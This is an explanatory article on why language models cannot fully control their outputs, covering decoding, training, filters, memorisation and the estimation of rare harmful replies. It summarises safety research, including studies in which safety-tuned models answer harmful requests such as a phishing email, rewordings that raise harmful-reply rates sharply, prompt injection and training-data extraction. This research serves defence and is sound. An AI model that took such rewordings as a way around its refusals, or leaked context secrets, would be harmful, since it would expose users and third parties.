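# Why generative models cannot fully control their outputs and may expose sensitive or inappropriate content

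## What does it mean to say that a model does not control its output?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models, as do many customer-service and office tools. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour and let it answer whatever users type. They do not write the replies, and nobody reads them before they appear on the screen. Most are usable, but occasionally one contains something the developer would have removed, such as a private person's phone number from a web page in the training text, a business's confidential instructions, or an insult.

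People worried early about what language models might produce. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the first to attract wide attention, and initially withheld the full version for fear of misuse. By 2021 researchers had made GPT-2 reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text, and generate abuse in response to harmless-looking prompts. Developers now admit that their own products can produce unwanted content. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* warn that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", and give as one reason that language models "are probabilistic". Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) quoted the same wording in July 2024. When OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, presented its latest list of risks in language-model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, urged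 designers to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled".

### One reply, from question to answer

Suppose a pharmacy has an assistant on its website. A customer types "When do you close on Sundays?" and the assistant replies "We close at four." The pharmacy is the operator, the business that builds a product on a developer's model. It has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question and that customers usually do not see. This prompt gives the opening hours, asks for polite answers, and lists the duty pharmacist's mobile number with a note that the number is for staff only. The system prompt, the customer's question and any documents the software looks up make up the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers.

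Software first cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reply so far is "We close at". The distribution might give 80% to "four", 15% to "4", 4% to "five" and 1% to all other tokens combined. At this point the model has produced only a list of probabilities, not a word.

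Decoding picks the word. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token, here "four". *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes the resulting text as often stable but prone to repetition. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, reports that applications seldom use greedy decoding. Most draw at random from the distribution instead, because that gives more varied text. If they draw each token with the probability the model assigns it, about four customers in a hundred will read "five" and may find the door locked.

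Developers can tame the draw. Temperature, written τ, divides every score before softmax does its work, so that a token i with score z gets the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

*BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, describes how sampling becomes greedy decoding as the temperature τ nears zero, and how every token becomes equally likely as τ grows without limit. Between these extremes, the odds change quickly with temperature. If "four" is 20 times as likely as "five" at a temperature of 1, it is 400 times as likely at 0.5 and only about 4.5 times as likely at 2.

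Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and divides the probability among them. With k set to 2, the pharmacy's assistant can write only "four" or "4" at this step. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a fixed k can let in gibberish when one or two tokens hold nearly all the probability, and that it discards good tokens when many are about equally good. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies with the distribution. Here, raising p from 0.9 to 0.97 adds "five" to the set of "four" and "4".

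Whichever token comes out, the software adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, until a special stop token comes up or the reply reaches a length limit, a loop that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out step by step. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

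Here c is the context and x_t is the token at step t. Because every token becomes part of the input for the next, a chance choice early in the reply can affect everything after it. Russinovich and colleagues describe a model that begins its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No" and then makes up an elaborate reason.

A model's output depends on the user's wording as well as on chance, and Google also mentions the "limitless ways" in which users can engage with Gemini. Greedy decoding in principle gives the same reply to the same context every time, but the developer has not chosen that reply. If the staff number is the most likely continuation of a customer's question, greedy decoding will print it for everyone who asks in those words. Russinovich and colleagues imagine a model that recalls a fact in 99% of draws and fails in 1%. They then imagine one without randomness that recalls the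 fact for 99% of the plausible ways of asking and fails for the rest. A user who gets the wrong answer cannot tell whether chance or the wording of the question caused it.

### Where people can step in

The probabilities in that loop come from a long development process, and people can intervene at several points in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into stages that run from data collection, through pre-training and post-training, to product integration and release.

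Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and a procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to improve its predictions. Developers clean the text beforehand. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes quality filters on every dataset and a further filter for content likely to lead to replies that break company policy. But nobody can check the result by reading it. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) noted that training data often ran to hundreds of terabytes and that even developers generally didn't know everything it contained.

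Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on sample answers, or reward it for outputs people prefer and penalise it for others. This changes the model's weights, and therefore its probabilities, but the assistant still writes by the same loop. Russinovich and colleagues add that a user's messages, and even the model's own earlier answers, can easily take a conversation outside the range of inputs for which post-training works.

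The operator of a product built on the model can write instructions in a system prompt, such as "this number is for staff only". These instructions don't guarantee what the model will output, because it processes them as text like any other. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". A customer's message is therefore part of the same text as the pharmacy's instructions and affects the same probabilities. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* recommends restrictions in the system prompt as a partial remedy but adds that they "may not always be honored".

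Developers can also add safeguards outside the model. A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's input or output and can block it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which surrounds its models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can therefore withhold a sentence that its model has already produced. All these safeguards have limits, so developers combine several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

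### What can come out

Some unwanted output repeats text from the model's training data, such as a person's address, a company's source code or pages of a copyrighted novel. The model can reproduce these passages because it has memorised them, that is, stored them in its weights. The operator of a product has usually never seen the training data and cannot delete anything from it.

A model can also reveal text from its context, such as the pharmacist's number, a document that a user has uploaded or a record that the software has looked up. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, a guide for people who build apps, treats this as a separate kind of leak from training text and as the more immediate one for them. It can happen without an attacker. Russinovich and colleagues describe how a customer-service model might receive an internal price list so that it can offer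 one customer a discount, and then copy the whole list into its email to that customer. The operator can guard against this kind of leak without relying on the model's behaviour, since a model cannot reveal the contents of a database it has no access to. In its 2026 list, OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders could discover system prompts and to keep passwords and other secrets out of them, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. On that advice, the pharmacy should never have put the staff number in the system prompt.

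Unsuitable content, such as a threat or a sexual remark, may be a sentence nobody has written before, so a search for copied passages will not find it. Whether it is unsuitable also depends on the reader and the setting, which a filter based on a list of forbidden words cannot take into account. Google, for example, bars gore and explicit sexual material from Gemini's output but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, artistic or scientific uses.

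Context can later become training text. A confidential memo that an employee pastes into a chatbot starts as context, but it becomes training text if the developer trains a model on users' conversations. OWASP therefore advises companies to clean user data before training and to let users opt out.

### Three meanings of "control"

Someone who complains that a model's output is out of control may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

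Developers have real control over how often a model produces a given kind of text. Cleaner data, post-training and filters all change that rate, and a developer can measure the change by counting such text across many replies. Ji and colleagues described success as often a matter of how frequently a model produces undesirable text rather than whether it does so at all. Developers cannot set the rate at will, however. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes getting the intended types of response consistently as challenging.

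A single reply is harder to control. A developer who has cut offensive replies from one in a thousand to one in a million still cannot predict which conversation will contain the next one. Products with few permitted outputs are an exception. Grammar-constrained decoding, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* lists alongside the greedy and random rules, blocks every token that would break a preset format. If the pharmacy's assistant could write nothing except a time of day, it could not insult anyone or give out a phone number, though it could still give the wrong time. It also could not answer any other kind of question. A developer can guarantee the form of the output this way, but only by giving up the open-ended conversation for which most people want a chatbot.

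The remaining meaning concerns whether the model itself can hold back something that its weights or context contain. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied this in three small open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. For example, they would ask for a description of an arctic environment and add "Do not mention white bear". They tested 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and trained simple classifiers to detect the banned concept in the model's internal activity. The classifiers detected a concept much more strongly when the prompt banned it than when the prompt left it out, but less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. The replies also leaned slightly towards the banned subject in meaning. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the banned words never appeared, but their method excluded replies containing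 those words from the analysis, so this result is poor evidence that the models obeyed.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that nine open models assigned to a forbidden word. The instruction "do not mention X" tended to make X more likely as the next word, especially when more text on the same topic followed the instruction. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models tested, showed little or no such effect. The effect may arise simply because forbidding a word by name puts it into the context. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot breaks such an instruction. They do suggest that a model can avoid a word while the subject remains active in its calculations.

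Newer reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can include checking whether the planned answer breaks a rule. This is closer to what people mean by self-control. But the model still generates the check token by token, as it does the answer, and the check can also be wrong.

### The argument in premises

The case for saying that a deployed model may always expose something it should not has four premises and a conclusion:

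1. A language model's output comes from probabilities that it learned from text.
2. That text includes private, copyrighted and offensive material.
3. Users supply part of the input, and the input changes the probabilities.
4. Training, instructions and filters lower the probability of bad output, but nobody has shown that they remove it.
5. So some exposure remains possible.

Each premise is tested separately below, but some start out more secure than others. Hardly anyone disputes that models write from learned probabilities or that users shape the input. Russinovich and colleagues hold that huge collections of training text scraped from the internet "necessarily include unsavory content", which is plausible but does not measure how much of the text is private or under copyright. The argument depends mostly on the claim about corrections. That claim has to cover filters as well as training,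 because a perfect filter would make the model's own probabilities irrelevant to what users see. It also concerns only what people have managed to show, so the conclusion is that nobody has ruled exposure out, not that exposure will occur in any particular product.

A model's lack of control over its output also does not mean that exposure is common. In OWASP's 2026 list, practitioners ranked prompt injection, in which something in the input makes a model behave as its developer did not intend, as the greatest risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that few clear cases reach the public record. The disclosure of sensitive information came second, and its ranking closely matched the incident record.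 Neither a ranking nor a count of incidents gives a rate per reply, which a sceptic would ask for because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter.

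## Why does a well-trained model still give some probability to text nobody wants?

Training lowers the probability of unwanted text but rarely brings it to zero, because the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives even very low scores a small positive probability. Whether the remaining probability matters depends on how large it is and how many replies the model writes.

### Why no token's probability reaches zero

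At a temperature of 1, softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each token's score and divides the result by the total for all tokens. Any finite power of e is positive and a model's scores are finite, so every token's probability is above zero, a property mathematicians call full support. Suppose that, at some step in the pharmacy assistant's reply, "four" scores 20 points more than a certain insult. The insult is then e to the power of −20, or about two billionths, as likely as "four". Widening the gap by ten points would make the insult another 22,000 times less likely, but no finite gap would make its probability zero.

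Software can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Computers round very small numbers to zero, so in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose score is about 104 below the highest gets a probability of zero. A program can also set a token's score to minus infinity, which is the usual way to block tokens that would break a preset format. But someone has to choose which tokens to block, and most words that are offensive in one sentence are harmless in another.

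Pre-training gives a model a reason to keep some probability on unpleasant text. At each step the procedure penalises the model by

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{the token that came next in the training text})$$

Training penalises a model based on the probability it gave to the correct next token. The penalty is about 0.01 if that probability was 99% and about 6.9 if it was 0.1%, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero. People do sometimes answer a polite question with an insult, so a model that ruled out insults would predict human writing badly. Post-training then makes such replies less likely, but it also changes the weights by finite amounts, so the probability of an insult doesn't reach zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) sums up earlier research as showing that safety tuning can suppress unsafe behaviour without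 eliminating it.

### From a token to a passage

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and products shrink quickly. Take a passage of 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. If the model gives each token 0.99, the passage has a probability of

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so even a model that is 99% sure at every step departs from the passage in about two draws out of five. If it gives each token 0.5, the result is

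$$0.5^{50} \approx 10^{-15}$$

and the passage will practically never appear word for word. This gap helps researchers to recognise memorised text, since a model is unlikely to give a long, distinctive passage a high probability by coincidence.

A model could produce any text, but that fact is not very informative. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token outputs. Nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will ever see.

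People who worry about a leak or an insult, however, seldom care about the exact words. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of two sentences that contain the same chemical instructions in a different order. A test that looks for one misses the other. The probability that a reply conveys a certain meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that convey it. A million wordings with a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> each have a combined probability of one in a million. The pharmacy's assistant could give out the staff number after "You can reach her on" or after "Her mobile is", in digits or spelled out, in English or in French.

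### What decoding can remove

Top-k and top-p sampling do give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. In the pharmacy example, setting k to 2 prevented the assistant from writing "five". It would also rule out the insult that scored 20 points below "four". This helps because a long reply gives the model many chances to sample an unlikely token.

These rules, however, select tokens by probability, not meaning, so an unwanted message remains possible if one of its wordings uses only permitted tokens at every step. The rules also make the permitted tokens more likely by dividing the removed tokens' probability among them. With k at 2, "four" rises from 80% to about 84%. If the second most likely token were the first digit of the staff number, its probability would rise too.

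Greedy decoding makes replies repeatable, but they can still be bad. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 requests for harmful material to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. One request was for an email to trick people into revealing their bank details. The researchers used no special wording to get round the refusals. They took one greedy reply to each request and drew 10,000 random replies at a temperature of 1, and another model judged which replies were harmful.

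| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Every model gave a harmful greedy reply to at least one request. The figures for random draws are less certain because the judge may have flagged some harmless replies. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would produce a "harmful" reply for about 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B shows that the judge made mistakes less often than that on Olmo's replies, but some of the other cases may still be false alarms. The users were also asking for harmful material, so the table doesn't show how often a model would insult someone who asked an ordinary question.

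Under greedy decoding, a model always picks its most probable token, so whether a rare output appears depends on the user's wording rather than on a random draw. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this with three tiny models of at most four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens, such as jumbled English words or scraps of computer code, and recorded which token each model ranked as most probable. They then selected tokens that ranked first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Establishing those rates took more than four billion inputs for each model and type of string. The inputs were nonsense and the tokens had nothing to do with harm, but the experiment shows that an output can be extremely rare without any randomness in the model.

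### What a small rate means at large scale

The expected number of failures is the average probability of a failure multiplied by the number of replies:

$$\text{expected failures} = p \times n$$

ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. It has gained many users since then. In November 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. Three billion replies a day is therefore probably a low estimate. At a hypothetical failure rate of one reply in ten million, which would be very good, that volume would still produce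 300 failures a day.

At the same rate, if the pharmacy's assistant wrote 200 replies a day, the owner could expect to wait about 137 years for the first failure.

An average of one failure a day does not mean that one will happen every day. Angell and colleagues imagine a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. A footnote in their paper equates the chance of at least one harmful reply with 1. The expected number is indeed one, but if the replies are independent, the chance of at least one is

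$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

and more than a third of days would pass without any. With 300 expected failures a day, on the other hand, a day without one is practically impossible.

Ordinary testing cannot detect such low rates. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n tests with no failures. At three billion replies a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 900,000 failures a day. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take 30 million tests with no failures.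 The limit also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the checker catches every failure.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI makes its tests more like real use. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predictions with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. Across several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

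OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At three billion messages a day, that is 15,000 cases daily. OpenAI also warns that a run of a million samples is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 10%.

### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each query was to cause a failure, even if none occurred. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn reply to it shows a particular behaviour. Two queries may each get ten harmless replies even though one would produce a harmful reply once in a thousand draws and the other once in a billion.

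The researchers were mainly interested in the most dangerous queries. They defined Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly what one should expect of the worst query among n. Their forecasts rest on a power law,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where C and α are numbers that the forecaster fits to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. A tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the pattern holds, the worst in 10,000 will have 10<sup>−2</sup> and the worst in 100,000 will have one in ten. A risk that looked negligible in the test would then be serious after release.

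To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking instructions for making it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before post-training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the case the paper highlights, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

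Some of the other forecasts were very inaccurate. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method forecast too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 replies. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure, because many small probabilities added up.

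Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were still good, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5. A harder problem is that the method assumes people will ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test, but attackers change their questions when one approach fails. The forecasts also went no further than about a thousand times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 test queries to three billion replies would mean extrapolating by a factor of three million.

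### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million by plain sampling takes millions of replies to a single query. Importance sampling reduces the work. The researcher draws replies from a second model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. If the original model gives a reply x the probability p(x) and the second model gives it q(x), the estimate from k replies is

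$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. A harmful reply with a probability of one in ten under the second model and one in 100,000 under the original therefore counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues made the second model by comparing the first model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference to that activity as the model wrote. This made it more willing to help with harmful requests. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to get matching estimates, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Wu and Hilton had also used importance sampling and found it the most accurate of the methods they tried, but they changed the inputs rather than the model.

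In a forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy altered so that it no longer refused requests. Varying the proportions gave them a series of models between the safe one and the unsafe one. The logarithm of the rate of harmful replies fell in roughly a straight line as the mixture came closer to the original. They could therefore measure the rate where failures were common and extend the line to the original model, where failures were too rare to observe directly.

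Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to identify which of these Qwen would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling. Because the test only sorted requests into two groups, it does not show how accurate each estimated rate is. They also caution that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

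Yang and colleagues estimated even lower probabilities. They trained the second model to produce the rare event while keeping it close enough to the original for the correction to work. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. The researchers tested the appearance of particular tokens because they could check the true probabilities independently. They used GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, which are far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

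Methods that rely on a second model need access to the original model's scores or weights, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only the model's replies in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They started from randomly generated prompts and moved step by step towards prompts that caused worse behaviour, tracking how rare each step was. They could estimate how often a model produced extremely long replies with as few as 200 queries, and did so for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But an overlong reply mainly wastes money, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

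### Can the probability be too small to matter?

Unwanted text always has some probability, but much of it is too improbable to worry about. At three billion replies a day, a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> would appear about once in 900 years. Showing that a passage's probability is above zero therefore doesn't establish whether it would appear that rarely or every day.

But a model that is very unlikely to give a harmful reply to one request can be much more likely to give one when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the refusals. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 at 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. At that rate, if all of ChatGPT's users sent only this request,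 the model would produce one harmful reply about every 67 days. When the request asked instead for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender", the estimate rose to 1.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or about one reply in 670.

That is a 300-million-fold increase, though it overstates the effect of a typical rewording because the researchers reported the most harmful of the 25 versions. The original estimate is also far too low to check by plain sampling. The researchers checked some of the rewrites with the highest estimates, and harmful replies appeared after fewer draws. A developer who measured only the first wording could reasonably have called the risk negligible, but would have been wrong about people who worded the request differently.

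Answering the sceptic's question therefore requires measuring the rate of each kind of failure for the people who will actually use the product. How much a given rate matters also depends on the harm. Among three billion replies a day, 300 disclosures of medical records would be far more serious than 300 rude remarks. OpenAI's simulation can provide rates for a leading product, but only for fairly common failures. Methods that can estimate rates as low as one in a billion have so far worked on small models and on events chosen because they were easy to check.

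## Why do models memorise parts of their training text?

Most long passages are too improbable for a model ever to produce word for word, but a few have a probability close to one because the model has memorised them. Models memorise text partly because training rewards it, and partly because some facts can't be learned any other way.

### How training leads to exact recall

Pre-training penalises a poor prediction by the same amount however the model arrived at it. Learning grammar lowers the penalty on millions of sentences, while storing a passage lowers it only on that passage, but some text can be predicted well only if it is stored. Suppose a web page in the training text gives a plumber's ten-digit phone number, and each digit is a separate token. No general rule predicts the digits, so a model that has not stored the number can at best give each digit about one chance in ten. The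 penalty is then about 2.3 per digit, or 23 for the whole number. Storing the number cuts the penalty almost to zero, so the training procedure adjusts the weights towards storing it whenever it processes the page.

Each training adjustment is small, and later adjustments for other text can partly undo it, but a passage that appears thousands of times gets thousands of adjustments in the same direction. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a test of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model whose training text is public. For many training documents, the model reproduced the second 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. These were especially software licences and other boilerplate that people copy into many files.

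According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in the early 2020s that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training text, and the amount of preceding text in the prompt. More preceding text narrows down what could come next. Thousands of phone numbers could follow "For more information, call", but only one fits when the prompt also includes a plumber's name and street.

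Newer experiments confirm that larger models memorise more. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it wrote the next 25. The smallest model, with about 350 million parameters (weights), completed 76,648 of these openings, while the largest, with 2.8 billion, completed 175,813.

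Repetition makes memorisation more likely but is not essential. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older open model, on 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each passage, had it generate 20 endings and picked the most likely one. With their best settings, this ending matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 50.7% of the passages. The passages came from a benchmark for research on extraction, so this is not the rate for ordinary text. The training text may also have contained slightly altered copies of the passages, since the count covered only identical ones.

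Writing one token at a time also favours exact copies of training text. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in several at once. When given the same personal details to complete, these models leaked substantially less than ordinary language models. The researchers also proved that, in general, filling in fewer blanks per step raises the chance of an exact copy, assuming that having more of the correct text in place never makes the remaining blanks harder to fill.

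### Why some facts have to be stored

Some memorisation may be necessary for accuracy, so better training might not remove it. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2019) argued that a program needs to memorise to come close to the best possible accuracy on data with a long tail, in which a few types are common and a great many are rare.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from 10,000 labelled photographs. Most show common species, but 500 each show a species that appears in no other photograph. The program can learn what a sparrow looks like from hundreds of pictures without memorising any one of them, but it has only one labelled picture of each rare species to learn from. If those 500 species make up 4% of the photographs it later has to name, a program that ignores single examples loses about four percentage points of accuracy.

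Feldman measures memorisation by comparing a program trained on all the examples with one trained on all except example i:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{right about } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right about } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

For a sparrow, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the result is close to zero. If a species has only one photograph, the first probability may be near one and the second near zero, which gives a result close to one.

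The program cannot store the useful rare examples and ignore the rest. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare type. The same applies to text. A sentence that occurs once may contain the only available date for a minor battle, which a user could reasonably ask about, or a private person's address, and the penalty is calculated the same way for both.

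Feldman's result concerns labels, which are much shorter than passages. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) described prediction problems, including a version of predicting the next symbol, in which any sufficiently accurate method must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even when most of that information is irrelevant to the task.

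Memorising irrelevant detail can be unavoidable for an accurate model. In a simplified case, the training data include just one document from a rare source. The model is later shown the beginning of a similar document, cut off at a point not known in advance, and has to predict the next symbol. Since any symbol might be tested, an accurate model has to store the whole document, although the test uses only one symbol from it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for other simple problems in which only one training example is relevant to the answer.

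These proofs concern idealised problems, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical data. They do not prove that a chatbot must store phone numbers. A developer could choose a model that is worse at rare facts, but that model might also be worse at handling new combinations of rare examples, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that storing the examples helps with this.

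### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small models by training them on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one such token takes 11 bits, so a whole string takes 704 bits.

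The researchers calculated how many bits it would still take to write down the strings with the help of the trained model, and counted the saving as memorised information. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimate gives

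$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is some 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times what the model could hold. Morris and colleagues put the text at around 7 terabytes, which is still about 1,900 times the model's capacity. On either estimate, the model cannot store most of its training text word for word.

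The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is less certain than this conclusion. The models in the random-string experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the result to 8 billion extrapolates it by a factor of 400. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier research, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. By these estimates, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold between 0.8 and 4 gigabytes.

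A few gigabytes can still hold a lot of sensitive text. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so 3.6 gigabytes could in principle hold more than 800 million of them. The space actually available is much smaller, because the same weights also have to encode vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge.

Morris and colleagues found that, on real text, their models memorised individual passages until the training data exceeded the models' capacity. After that, the models memorised less of any particular passage and learned more general patterns, which made them better at predicting new text. A model trained on a very large collection therefore memorises little of a typical passage, but it can memorise much more of passages that appear many times or that nothing else in the collection helps to predict.

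### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training text and gives the model the first 50 as a prompt. If greedy decoding then produces the other 50 exactly, researchers count the passage as extracted.

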